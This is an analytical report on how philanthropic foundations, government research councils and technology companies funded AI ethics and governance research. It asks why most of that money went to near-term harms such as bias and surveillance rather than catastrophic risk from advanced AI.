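The Ford and MacArthur foundations came to AI through work on technology and social justice. Ford's programme was called Technology and Society, and MacArthur's was called Technology in the Public Interest. Eric Sears of MacArthur told the evaluators in February 2022 that many AI fellowships were aimed at people who were already in the field and doing well financially. He wanted more fellowships for people from historically marginalised communities, and saw a chance for philanthropy to "advance the AI field in a more equitable direction". His concern was about who gets to shape AI, which is compatible with worrying about catastrophe but leads to different grants.

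Ford did support some work on international competition. DigiChina, New America's China project, later moved to Stanford University and secured several years of funding from Ford, according to Etulain and colleagues. This is the clearest case of Ford funding work on a subject close to CSET's.

Hewlett had the most relevant experience. In 2014 its Cyber Initiative gave MIT, Stanford and Berkeley $15 million each for research on cybersecurity policy, which, like AI governance, deals with technical dangers that governments understand poorly. Hewlett gave only $1 million to the 2017 AI fund. It was also one of the smaller funders of CSET, the largest organisation that Open Philanthropy supported in the field.

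### The European AI Fund

In Europe, several foundations pooled their money in the European AI Fund. According to Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund*, their staff had met at Mozilla's Berlin office about a year earlier to discuss how to influence the direction of AI. They agreed that public interest groups needed a say in policy alongside the big technology companies. The first backers were the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate (part of Omidyar's group), Mozilla, the Oak Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Stiftung Mercator. A year later, Ford, the Robert Bosch Foundation and Fondation Nicolas Puech were also supporting the fund.

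The European AI Fund launched in September 2020 with €1 million for an open call, according to Philea's *European AI Fund is launched by consortium of foundations working in Europe* (2020). The fund's *Open Call for Funding* (2020) invited applications from groups that wanted to influence how Europe or its member states governed data and AI. The first stage required only a short questionnaire. The fund received 220 applications from 28 countries, asked 32 groups for full proposals and chose 16. It raised the budget to €1.55 million because it thought the work was urgent. The grants averaged about €97,000 and were for 12 to 18 months.

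Some winners, such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now, already specialised in technology. Others represented patients, undocumented migrants, sex workers, or people who face racism. The donors wanted these groups to learn enough about AI to speak for their members. The fund also invited six organisations to study how governments had used technology during the pandemic. One of them, the Ada Lovelace Institute, wrote a report on vaccine passports.

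European AI Fund's *Annual Report August 2020* (2021) sets out the harms that worried the donors:

- state surveillance, such as facial recognition by the police
- manipulation of democracy through fake news and deepfakes
- discrimination by automated decisions, for example about benefits or prison sentences
- profiling by companies for jobs, banking, insurance and advertising
- concentration of market power in a few firms

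The fund's list does not include loss of control over an advanced system. The fund said the list was incomplete, but this is a striking omission if anyone there thought the risk was important. The closest item is the concentration of power, which also worries some people who study transformative AI, but the fund was concerned about monopoly and falling standards in today's markets.

### Why they chose near-term harms

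Near-term harms had victims whom donors could identify. If software wrongly rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, that person may be jailed until trial. One grantee of the 2017 fund worked with a New York cancer centre and found that none of the major dermatology data sets it assessed was representative of different skin colours. Doctors can check that claim today, a hospital can act on it, and a trustee can see why it matters without having a view about superintelligence.

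Near-term harms also fitted programmes that the foundations already ran. A foundation with decades of civil rights work could treat a biased algorithm as a new form of an old problem, and it already had the staff, contacts and lawyers to work on it. European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, published under the European fund's later name, reports that many of the fund's partners are exploring how AI affects "their wider mission on social justice, democracy and human rights". Work on transformative AI would have needed a new programme and new staff able to judge proposals.

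Existing grantees also needed money. When the European AI Fund spoke to groups that were tracking technology in the pandemic, it found that some badly needed money and that a lot of important work might stop without it. It later commissioned interviews with civil society groups and academics about their needs. According to its report *How to Fund Public Interest Work Around AI in Europe?* (2021), interviewees most often ranked investigations and court cases first. Research came third, and only if it had a specific purpose, such as finding out where governments used AI or showing that a system didn't work.

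These requests were more pressing because the European Union was negotiating its AI law and two other laws on digital companies. The European Commission also planned to invest €1 billion a year in AI, and hoped governments and companies would bring the yearly total to €20 billion. A consumer group that missed those negotiations might have to live with the results for a decade. Nobody was negotiating a treaty on transformative AI in 2020, so funders could justify delaying work on governing it.

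The foundations probably also doubted that anyone could act on speculative risks. This is partly an inference from the work they asked for. The Knight Foundation wanted evidence-based work that led to solutions, and the European fund's advisers recommended research to test whether claims about AI were true. Researchers can test claims about a benefits system by examining its decisions, but they can't do this for a machine that nobody has built. The European fund also complained that hype made it hard for the public to challenge misleading claims. A foundation that thought companies were exaggerating what AI could do would naturally be wary of people who said it might become powerful enough to kill everyone.

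The doubt was partly reasonable, since Open Philanthropy, which did take catastrophic risk seriously, also struggled to find governance grants that it trusted to help. J. Nathan Matias, whose research group CivilServant studied online harassment with money from the 2017 fund, told the evaluators that companies used his results because he could estimate how much a given change would reduce the problem. GovAI could not give a government a similar estimate of a treaty's effect.

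### The case for funding work on catastrophic risk

If a government or company lost control of a very powerful AI system, the migrants and patients these foundations try to protect would be no safer than anyone else. But people harmed by a biased algorithm today can complain, go to court and join an organisation that applies for a grant, whereas nobody yet knows who would die in an AI accident in 2040, and some of those people have not been born.

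This is a serious problem for a funder that learns what matters by asking civil society. The co-chairs of the European fund argued that "in the debate over AI rules, the voice of civil society often gets lost". Future victims have even less of a voice. The first 220 applicants worked on subjects such as discrimination, workers' rights, health and policing, because organised groups already cared about them. The fund was unlikely to hear much about transformative AI from these applicants, however carefully it listened.

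If the 2017 fund had put another 5 per cent of its grants into research on governing transformative AI, the field would have received about $1.2 million more, which is over half of Farquhar's forecast for a year of AI strategy research. The civil rights work would have lost one or two of its larger grants. Researchers would also have had a source of income independent of Open Philanthropy, on which the field was then starting to depend.

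The argument became weaker after January 2019. By the time the European fund opened, Open Philanthropy had committed $55 million to CSET alone, more than 30 times the budget of the European open call. A donor in Brussels could fairly say that work on catastrophic risk already had a billionaire funder, unlike work on undocumented migrants. But that defence depends on what other donors were funding, so it doesn't apply to choices made in 2017, when the mainstream donors had more money for AI governance than anyone else.

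Grants for work on near-term harms may have helped with governing transformative AI anyway. AI Now developed a way for public agencies to assess an algorithm before they use it, and reported that Canada's government had proposed to require such assessments. Officials who learn to demand evidence about a benefits system will have some practice when they need to check a more dangerous system, though it is hard to say how much. But a ban on face surveillance, for example, offers few lessons about how to stop a race between countries.

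### The nuclear precedent

Large foundations had funded work on catastrophic risk before. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that, like the Nunn–Lugar programme that followed it, dealt with weapons that could kill millions of people. MacArthur later became one of the most active American foundations on AI and society. Its staff and trustees can't have believed that catastrophes were outside philanthropy's role.

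But the nuclear danger was easier to act on. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and its warheads were real objects that somebody had to guard. It was hard to see how securing or dismantling a warhead would make the world more dangerous, so the donors had much less of Muehlhauser's uncertainty about whether their work would help or harm. Two senators were ready to sponsor a law, and Congress could pay for the work. An AI funder in 2017 would have been paying researchers to work out which policies to ask for.

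Nuclear policy also had experts whom cautious trustees could rely on. By 1991 physicists, former officials and political scientists had been arguing about nuclear weapons for more than 40 years. Farquhar, by contrast, had found only Dafoe's small group at Yale working on the international relations of advanced AI. The field needed money to become established, so a foundation that waited for an established field would have waited a long time. James Martin and the Leverhulme Trust had not waited, but both had gone looking for unusual questions.

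A more practical obstacle was that foundations organise their work into programmes. MacArthur's nuclear experts could have funded studies of AI in nuclear command without taking a view on superintelligence, because the weapons already existed, but MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field. Its remaining AI work was in a programme on technology and the public interest, where civil rights and fairness were more natural subjects. Some foundations may also have disliked the links between transformative AI governance and effective altruism, but the need to fit existing programmes would explain much of the lack of funding even without that.

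### Since 2023

The same foundations now have far more money for AI, but they still focus on near-term concerns. Ford, MacArthur, the Omidyar Network, Mozilla and six others announced Humanity AI on 14 October 2025, with $500 million over five years, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). That is $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* lists democracy, education, culture, work and security as the priorities, and its examples of security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. In September, Humanity AI (2026) announced a $10 million open call for community-led projects on education, work and the arts. By then some heads of the leading AI companies were calling for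 slower development, so a lack of public alarm can't fully explain why these foundations choose other subjects.

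## Government research councils

Research councils start new programmes more slowly than private foundations, which need only their trustees' agreement, but they have far more money. The American National Science Foundation (NSF) spends about $8 billion a year, roughly $1 billion of it on computer science. One per cent of its computer science spending would have covered almost everything Sebastian Farquhar expected the AI safety field to spend in 2017.

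Funding from government research councils would also have been independent of Open Philanthropy. But the clearest case of a council funding research on governing transformative AI before 2023 is a single European grant to Nick Bostrom, though the grant's official title refers to environmental decisions.

### How a council decides

Councils run open schemes and themed calls. In an open scheme, researchers propose any project and compete with all other applicants. For a themed call, the council works with ministries and senior academics to choose a subject, then publishes a description of what it wants.

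A political scientist who in 2018 wanted three years of funding to study whether countries could verify a treaty on advanced AI probably wouldn't have found a themed funding call that fit, because ministries mostly want help with decisions they already face, and no government was negotiating such a treaty.

Legislators also influence the themes. An American defence law, summarised in part in a forum post titled *CIV*, lets the NSF set up AI research institutes. An institute can work on a general problem such as trustworthiness or on a single sector such as health care or education, and it has to study the ethics and safety of using AI there. That rule is sensible for hospital software, but research on treaties between governments doesn't fit into any sector. The NSF put $140 million into seven more institutes in 2023, and its announcement, *NSF announces 7 new National Artificial Intelligence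 Research Institutes*, lists "ethical and trustworthy AI" as one of the aims.

If a researcher applied to an open scheme, the funder would have had difficulty finding people to judge her proposal. At the US National Science Foundation, a programme officer usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts in its field and makes sure that none has a conflict of interest, according to its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). An officer who ruled out the friends and collaborators of Allan Dafoe's small group would have had to ask specialists in arms control, computer science or law, each of whom could judge only part of the proposal. Bammer argues in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* that reviewers from a single discipline may be poorly equipped to assess how a project plans to combine several.

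The reviewers then apply two main criteria, the project's potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society. She could do well on both. But the NSF also asks them whether the plan has a sound rationale and a way to assess success, how well qualified the applicant is, and whether she has the resources she needs. She can't test a treaty governing a machine that nobody has built, and her publications are on other subjects, since almost nobody had a record in AI governance in 2018.

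She could make the project look more feasible by studying how inspectors verified nuclear treaties and adding a chapter on AI. That might be the better project, but it would be mostly about nuclear weapons.

NSF reviewers only advise. The programme officer weighs their views and recommends a decision to a more senior official, so an officer who liked an odd proposal could argue for it. This gives the NSF some of the flexibility that Tallinn's fund got from its recommenders, though the officer still has to justify the choice to colleagues. The NSF tries to answer applicants within six months.

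### How reviewers treat new and mixed subjects

Researchers have complained for decades that this system punishes originality. *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* collected such complaints from 11 groups of researchers, and one researcher called the emphasis on track records a "disciplinary straightjacket". People whose proposals have failed have a reason to blame the system, but several studies have tested the complaint more directly.

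Research on AI governance nearly always crosses disciplines. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) used anonymised data on all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014, including the rejected ones. Applicants had chosen from 1,238 research fields and given each chosen field a percentage. Bromham and her colleagues scored the proposals with a measure ecologists use to describe how varied the species in a place are. A project in one field scores 0 and a project split evenly between very distant fields scores close to 1, so biology and art together score higher than biochemistry and genetics.

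More interdisciplinary proposals won funding less often. In a model fitted to the data, the chance of success was 20.5 per cent for a project in one field and 14.7 per cent for a project with the maximum interdisciplinarity score. The pattern held across nearly all disciplines, and differences between universities did not explain it.

Bromham and colleagues had no independent measure of proposal quality, so they could not tell whether reviewers were prejudiced against interdisciplinary proposals or fairly judged them to be weaker. Interdisciplinary teams need time to learn each other's technical language, and their proposals may on average be less focused.

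The Australian Research Council responded by letting applicants mark their proposals as interdisciplinary and by recruiting reviewers with broader expertise. In the Australian Senate's *Interdisciplinary projects*, it reported that 18.5 per cent of such proposals succeeded in 2017, against 18.7 per cent of all proposals. Excluding the interdisciplinary proposals from the second figure raises it only to about 19 per cent. These similar rates are weak evidence that the changes solved the problem, because 59 per cent of the funded projects now counted as interdisciplinary. So broad a category probably includes many biochemists working with geneticists, so its success rate is a poor guide to how a lawyer working with a computer scientist would fare.

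Evidence on how grant reviewers treat novelty comes mostly from medicine. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped an American medical school run a real grant competition. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities. A little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel proposals got lower ones.

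They also found that evaluators gave lower scores to work close to their own. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and novelty had a similar effect. This conflicts with part of the usual account of new fields. A proposal on AI treaties would have gone mainly to reviewers from other subjects. On this evidence, they might have scored it higher than a specialist, who would have seen more of its flaws.

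Random assignment makes the result about closeness fairly secure. The result about novelty is weaker, because nobody can make a proposal more novel without changing other things about it. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel ideas may succeed less often.

In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) got around this problem by using imaginary proposals. They recruited 605 people who had reviewed for the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, or for similar bodies. Each read two short summaries. One described a project with no weaknesses, and the other added some risk in the method, the applicant's background or both, but kept the work's importance and originality the same. The risks predicted the scores better than the strengths did.

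One of their examples of a risk is an applicant moving into a new area, which describes nearly everyone who took up AI governance before 2018. They also gave the reviewers a personality test of openness to new experience, a rough proxy for risk tolerance, and found that it did not predict the scores, so a council can't count on solving the problem by choosing more adventurous reviewers. But fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted took part, and reviewers may behave differently on a real panel than in a 13-minute survey.

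Two other studies reached similar results for European funders. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence that the European Research Council, which exists to fund ambitious science, penalises high-risk research, and that a Swiss programme gave lower ratings to scientists who do novel research. According to *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, reviewers largely judged Katalin Karikó's grant applications too original and risky to fund, though her work later made the mRNA vaccines against Covid possible.

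The strongest contrary evidence comes from journals. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. Editors more often accepted papers that cited unusual combinations of journals, the study's measure of novelty, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. So experts don't dislike new ideas in general.

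The difference may arise because a journal's reviewer has a finished paper to read, while a grant reviewer has to guess how a project will turn out, as *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* points out. Feasibility therefore matters much more in grant review. This also suggests that research on governing transformative AI would have been easier to publish than to fund. If so, the field would have needed somebody else to fund its first papers.

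This can explain why there were few grants, but probably not why there were almost none. On the Australian figures, 40 proposals with the highest possible score for interdisciplinarity would have won about six grants, compared with eight for 40 proposals in a single field. A further penalty for novelty would lower that number, but hardly to zero. Unless reviewers were much harsher about AI than these studies suggest, few people can have applied.

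Some AI governance researchers may have applied once and given up. Boudreau and colleagues cite research finding that between a third and a half of rejected applicants drop the project, and other studies finding that reviewers agree only slightly more than chance would predict. A researcher who abandoned AI governance after one rejection may therefore have been unlucky with the panel. Councils could check how many AI governance proposals they received, since the Australian council has shown that it can release anonymised data on rejected bids.

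### Programmes on fairness, trust and ethics

Research councils funded work on AI and society before 2023, and their budgets were far larger than the AI strategy budgets Farquhar counted.

| Programme | Main subjects | Public and partner money |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI (NSF, from 2019) | Bias, transparency and accountability in automated decisions | up to $20m |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (UK Research and Innovation, from 2020) | Safety, security, trust and regulation of autonomous machines | £33m |
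| SIENNA (EU, from 2017) | Ethics of genomics, human enhancement, AI and robotics | about €4m |
| SHERPA (EU, from 2018) | Ethics and human rights in AI and big data | about €3m |

Amazon supplied up to half of the money for the NSF's Fairness in AI program. The projects dealt with the kind of harm that worried the Ford and MacArthur foundations, but the NSF wanted computational research, while the foundations often paid for campaigns and journalism.

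UK Research and Innovation, which brings together Britain's research councils, funded a programme made up of a central hub and several research groups. One group, led from Edinburgh, worked on governance and regulation. The programme typically studied machines such as drones and driverless cars, and regulators typically asked who should answer for the machines' mistakes. The money came from a fund meant to match research to government departments' priorities.

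Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, funded SIENNA and SHERPA. The European Commission sets the programme's themes in multi-year plans after consulting national governments, and applicants have to show how their project fits them. In both projects, universities and other partners from several countries worked together to produce ethical guidance for companies and policymakers. SIENNA's work on human enhancement shows that a public funder could support research on technologies some way off, but neither project was mainly about catastrophic risk.

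Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers worked together in several of these programmes, so mixing disciplines did not rule out funding. Once a council has set money aside for trustworthy machines, a proposal that combines law and robotics only has to beat similar proposals, whereas in an open scheme it has to beat well-established work in physics or history. For a subject as small as AI governance, the choice of themes therefore mattered more than the scoring of proposals. If a council had reserved £3 million for the governance of transformative AI in 2018 and enough good people had applied, reviewers would have had to recommend somebody.

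The councils' choice had some justification. Regulators had to deal with driverless cars and biased software within a few years, and public officials have to explain their spending to politicians. A minister can defend research on driverless cars much more easily than research on a machine that may never exist. But the councils also fund pure mathematics and the study of distant galaxies, so a lack of immediate practical use can't fully explain their choice.

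### Nick Bostrom's European grant

On 25 August 2015, the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* announced that the European Research Council had given Bostrom an Advanced Grant. The grant was €2,066,976, or about $2.3 million at the time, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Uncertainty and Precaution*, which copies the EU's open data. This was more than the $1.5 million the Future of Life Institute had recommended for his joint centre with Cambridge less than two months earlier.

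Oxford gave the UnPrEDICT project's full name as "Uncertainty and Precaution—Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", while CORDIS, the EU's project database, has "Environmental Decisions" in place of "Ethical Decisions". The Future of Humanity Institute told its readers that the money would let Bostrom and his team continue their work on existential risk.

In the copied data, the project runs from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2020. However, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* covers work up to 31 March 2021, so the council probably extended the project by six months.

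Bostrom's subject was the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious danger even before scientists are sure it is real. He saw two problems with it. Research can itself be dangerous, for instance when scientists make a virus more infectious to study it. And many decisions depend less on the science than on moral questions, such as how much people today owe to future generations. He proposed to combine voting theory with work on moral uncertainty, so that people unsure which moral view was right could still reach a decision. He would then test the results on geoengineering, biotechnology that people could misuse, and "automation and machine intelligence".

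AI was one of three case studies in a project on how to make decisions. By the last report, Bostrom's team had replaced geoengineering, the most obviously environmental of the three, with information hazards (dangers that come from spreading knowledge).

The grant's results were much closer to AI governance than its title suggests. CORDIS lists 14 publications from the grant, and three of them are clearly about governing advanced AI. One is about what happens if developers publish their work openly. Another, which Bostrom wrote with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, is about what policies for superintelligent AI should aim for. The third is a proposal for a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to share any extraordinary profits. There are five if we also count Eric Drexler's long report on how advanced AI might develop and a paper by Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe on attack and defence.

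If each publication used an equal share of the money, governance and strategy received between €0.4 million and €0.7 million. This estimate is crude, because a report can cost far more than a short paper and Open Philanthropy was paying for much of FHI by 2017. On this estimate, the European Research Council was still one of the larger early supporters of the subject, and its contribution was larger than any governance grant from Musk's money except the one to Bostrom's centre.

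Advanced Grants suited him unusually well because they are for senior researchers with ambitious projects of their own choosing, so he didn't have to wait for a call on his subject. They are also hard to win. The council chose 9.6 per cent of a record 3,329 proposals in its latest round, according to the University of Oxford's *Fourteen Oxford academics awarded major European Research Council Advanced Grants* (2026). He had directed FHI for almost a decade and had edited a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks with Milan Ćirković. REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, an entry in a British assessment of university research, lists the book. Few other people who worked on advanced AI had a comparable track record.

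The grant for FHI's earlier European project, on human enhancement, also went to Oxford philosophers, who studied an ethical question that experts already knew how to judge. In both European projects, as at the Leverhulme Trust's Cambridge centre, established academics worked on a subject much broader than AI.

### The NSF's safety call of 2023

On 27 February 2023, the NSF published its first call for research proposals on a theme close to the concerns of the AI safety field. The programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, offered $20 million over two years for research on making machine-learning systems safe. That was about 1 per cent of the NSF's spending on computer science in each year.

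Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the programme. The NSF's call does not state how much the partners contributed, but Open Philanthropy records a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme. That is a quarter of the total, so taxpayers provided the other $15 million.

Open Philanthropy's money may have mattered most at the start. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the post that announced the programme to the AI safety community, said the programme had taken "a year of negotiation" and called Open Philanthropy's support "essential". The talks must therefore have begun in early 2022, well before ChatGPT's release that November made AI safety a popular subject. "Essential" may be generous, since the author presumably wanted to thank a donor, but the NSF had run for decades without such a programme and started this one when Open Philanthropy offered to share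 the cost.

Open Philanthropy could observe the review process and read anonymous reviews, but the NSF alone chose the winners. Open Philanthropy's employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. It had helped pick the winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, but with the NSF its influence came earlier, through the choice of subject.

The NSF's call for proposals covered a technical subject. It offered up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones. Each proposal had to describe the parts of a system that learn from data, define safety precisely and explain how the researchers would test whether the system met the definition. The NSF would return any proposal that lacked a required section without review, so a proposal to study how governments should inspect AI companies would not have reached a reviewer.

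Some of the NSF's wording came close to the concerns of people who study transformative AI. Its examples of dangerous behaviour included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it welcomed work on examining a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary tests would miss.

The first awards were more conventional. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists 11 projects, which received an average of just under $1 million each. At least six were about robots, vehicles, power networks or other autonomous machines. Two were about generative AI, including one at Harvard that was the only project to mention the long term in its title. None was about governance. So $20 million is a generous estimate even for technical research on transformative AI.

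A donor might have been able to do the same for governance. Open Philanthropy's $5 million helped to bring in three times as much public money, a much better ratio than it got from CSET. The NSF also funds social science, so a call on AI and international security was conceivable. But Open Philanthropy already found governance grants hard to choose, and in a council's competition it would have had to leave the choice to others. There were also few established researchers to apply, so a call in 2018 might have produced a lot of ordinary political science labelled as work on advanced AI.

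Public bodies have spent more on AI safety since then. The UK AI Security Institute announced £8.5 million in 2024 for research on protecting society from the risks of AI, and in 2025 it and its partners launched the Alignment Project, which mainly funds technical work. In the United States, the NSF and the military research agency DARPA planned a joint forum for 2026 that would award university researchers $750,000 to $3 million per project, according to Granted AI, a website for grant applicants.

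## Technology companies as funders of AI policy research

Before 2023, technology companies gave money to universities, hired their own policy researchers, and set up a joint body called the Partnership on AI. Amazon paid up to half the cost of the US National Science Foundation's programme on fairness in AI. The two best-documented gifts to academic research funded work on near-term questions such as fairness and privacy. The companies' own staff, mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, did most of their work on governing transformative AI.

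### Policy teams at OpenAI and DeepMind

In 2016 hardly anyone at these companies worked on governance. Sebastian Farquhar estimated that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain (then a separate research group at Google) had a combined budget of $1.6 million that year, about a quarter of all AI safety spending, and he classed all three teams as technical. In his post for AI Impacts, he estimated that DeepMind had three to four full-time safety researchers at the end of the year, most of them new, and that the other two teams each had the equivalent of half to one and a half.

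The companies then began to hire from the institutes that philanthropists had funded. DeepMind opened its Ethics & Society unit in October 2017, with Nick Bostrom among its outside advisers. Miles Brundage left FHI for OpenAI's policy team in 2018, and Allan Dafoe went to DeepMind in 2021. Neither company published a budget for this work. At Farquhar's rough estimate of $300,000 a person per year, a team of five would have cost $1.5 million a year, as much as the Leverhulme Trust's average yearly grant to its Cambridge centre.

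In 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, recommended $30 million for it over three years. OpenAI's early policy research was therefore not funded purely by company money.

OpenAI published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* in 2019. Two of its employees, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, wrote the paper with Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Toronto who also advised OpenAI on policy. They argued that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety. Each company might prefer that everyone took more care, yet fear losing ground if it slowed down alone. They looked for conditions that make cooperation easier, such as trust between the companies and a shared loss if something goes wrong.

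The second, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), was much larger, with more than 50 authors, including Brundage, Dafoe, Shahar Avin of CSER and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They studied how outsiders could check a developer's claims about its own systems, and proposed outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, shared records of accidents and better ways to measure how much computing power a project uses. Donors paid for a good part of this work, although it looks like a company publication. OpenAI paid its own staff, but the academics mostly had salaries from institutes that relied on Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn or the Leverhulme Trust.

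Both papers deal with problems that would matter a great deal for transformative AI, though many of the second paper's proposals would work just as well for today's systems.

### Facebook's gift to Munich

In January 2019, Facebook announced $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. This was about a seventh of the $55 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for CSET the same month.

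In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (2019), Quiñonero Candela, Facebook's director of applied machine learning, listed safety, privacy, fairness and transparency as subjects for the institute. Christoph Lütge, the business ethicist who led it, added questions about medical treatment and the data people leave behind online. The institute's first projects ranged from autonomous vehicles to regulation, according to AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019). None of these announcements mentions catastrophic risk.

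The terms would have allowed it, though. Lütge told Times Higher Education that he had "clear statements" on paper that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked, and that he would not have accepted the money otherwise. He planned to hire doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts instead of permanent professors, so that the institute would be under less pressure to please Facebook when the grant ran out. He also said no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board.

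Facebook described a slightly closer relationship. Quiñonero Candela wrote that the company would "help offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals", making them more useful in practice. A company that comments on proposals can influence them without a vote, especially if the researchers hope for a second grant.

Outsiders could not easily check Facebook's contract with the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The Green politician Verena Osgyan asked Bavaria's government for the contract's wording, according to the parliamentary record *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2019). The science ministry replied that Facebook could have no influence on the research, but the ministry was relying on what TUM had told it and did not have the exact text.

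Far more public money was available for AI research in Germany than Facebook gave TUM. The federal government told parliament that it was providing €500 million to strengthen its AI strategy in 2019 and the following years. Facebook's gift, which German officials put at €6.5 million, was 1.3 per cent of that. TUM presented the gift as a way to speed up plans that went back to 2012, when it founded a centre on technology and society. The university was probably already interested in the subject, so Facebook's main contribution was to let it hire sooner.

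A German news article, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, called Facebook's gift a successful marketing measure. Lütge did not really dispute that. He thought it acceptable for Facebook to improve its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer, but warned that the company could not donate the money and then ignore the findings.

### Amazon's share of the fairness programme

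Amazon promised the programme up to $10 million over three years, saying it needed fair systems to keep its customers' trust. The NSF (2019) call offered about $7.6 million in the first year for six to nine projects, each worth $750,000 to $1.25 million.

Amazon took no part in choosing the winners, but the call for proposals ruled out most research on governance. The lead researcher needed expertise in computer science, and every project had to "show computational innovation". A lawyer could join a team to study, for example, who should pay when an algorithm discriminates, but was very unlikely to qualify to lead one.

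The call also described its purpose as "broadened acceptance of AI systems". That purpose fits research on how to make a system fair enough for people to trust better than it fits research on whether a government should use the system, or whether anyone should build it. The NSF may have chosen this wording without Amazon's help, since public agencies like to support national industries too. Winning teams also had to attend two meetings a year with people from government and industry, one in Washington and one in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

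The projects whose titles NSF has published include work on machine translation, fair auctions and prices, and the risk scores that courts use for young offenders. These subjects have little to do with transformative AI.

NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the listed award budgets leave out Amazon's contribution, so their total understates the programme's funding. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) put Amazon's contribution at roughly $10 million.

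Facebook and Amazon together promised up to $17.5 million, nearly six times what Elon Musk's two grant rounds provided for governance and strategy under the broad definition. Probably none or almost none of the money paid for research on catastrophic risk.

### The Partnership on AI

Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice for AI and study how it affects people. Non-profits could also join, and FHI and the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge did in 2017. One of the partnership's themes was "safety-critical AI", so its scope included the risks of advanced systems, but it also covered jobs, fairness and the social uses of AI.

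*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) collected complaints from members of the Partnership on AI. One was that neither the ACLU nor MIT nor any other non-profit had "any power in this partnership", and that their names mostly helped the companies look legitimate. Access Now, a human rights group that later won money from the European AI Fund, resigned in 2020, having seen no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly.

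These complaints come from critics, and a satisfied member would have had less reason to write a public letter. But Access Now had taken part in the partnership, so its account deserves some weight. Facebook had at least promised not to interfere with Lütge's research at the Munich institute. The partnership had no such protection, and its member companies belonged to the body that wrote the recommendations.

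### The Grey Hoodie study

"The Grey Hoodie Project", by Abdalla and Abdalla, examines how many academics who write about AI ethics have financial ties to large technology companies. Its title refers to Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's secret search for scientists who would speak against limits on smoking.

One study covered all 267 tenure-track research professors, excluding retirees, in the computer science departments at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The researchers checked each professor for signs of funding from 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI. They recorded "yes", "no" or, if the professor had published too little about their funding, "unknown". Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020.

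| Professors | Number | Direct company funding, among those with known funding | Any financial tie, among those with known ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 58% (48 of 83) | 88% (75 of 85) |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 49 | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

"Any financial tie" includes a company fellowship during a doctorate, a summer internship or consulting work, however long ago. Mohamed Abdalla himself would qualify because he had interned at Google, as he disclosed in the paper.

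The percentages also exclude the "unknown" group, which includes 16 of the ethics professors, about a third of them. If none of those 16 had direct funding, the true share would be 39 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 71 per cent. For ties of any kind, the range is 65 to 98 per cent, so even the low figures for both measures are substantial.

The direct funding figures in the table's middle row matter more than the famous 97 per cent. Companies had directly funded 58 per cent of the AI professors with known funding, and the same share of those who had written about ethics. These figures give no sign that companies singled out ethicists. Companies seem to have funded AI professors in general, some of whom also wrote about ethics. Professors who had written about ethics were more likely to have a tie of some kind, but there were only 33 of them, and three fewer with a tie would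 bring their share down to that of AI professors as a whole.

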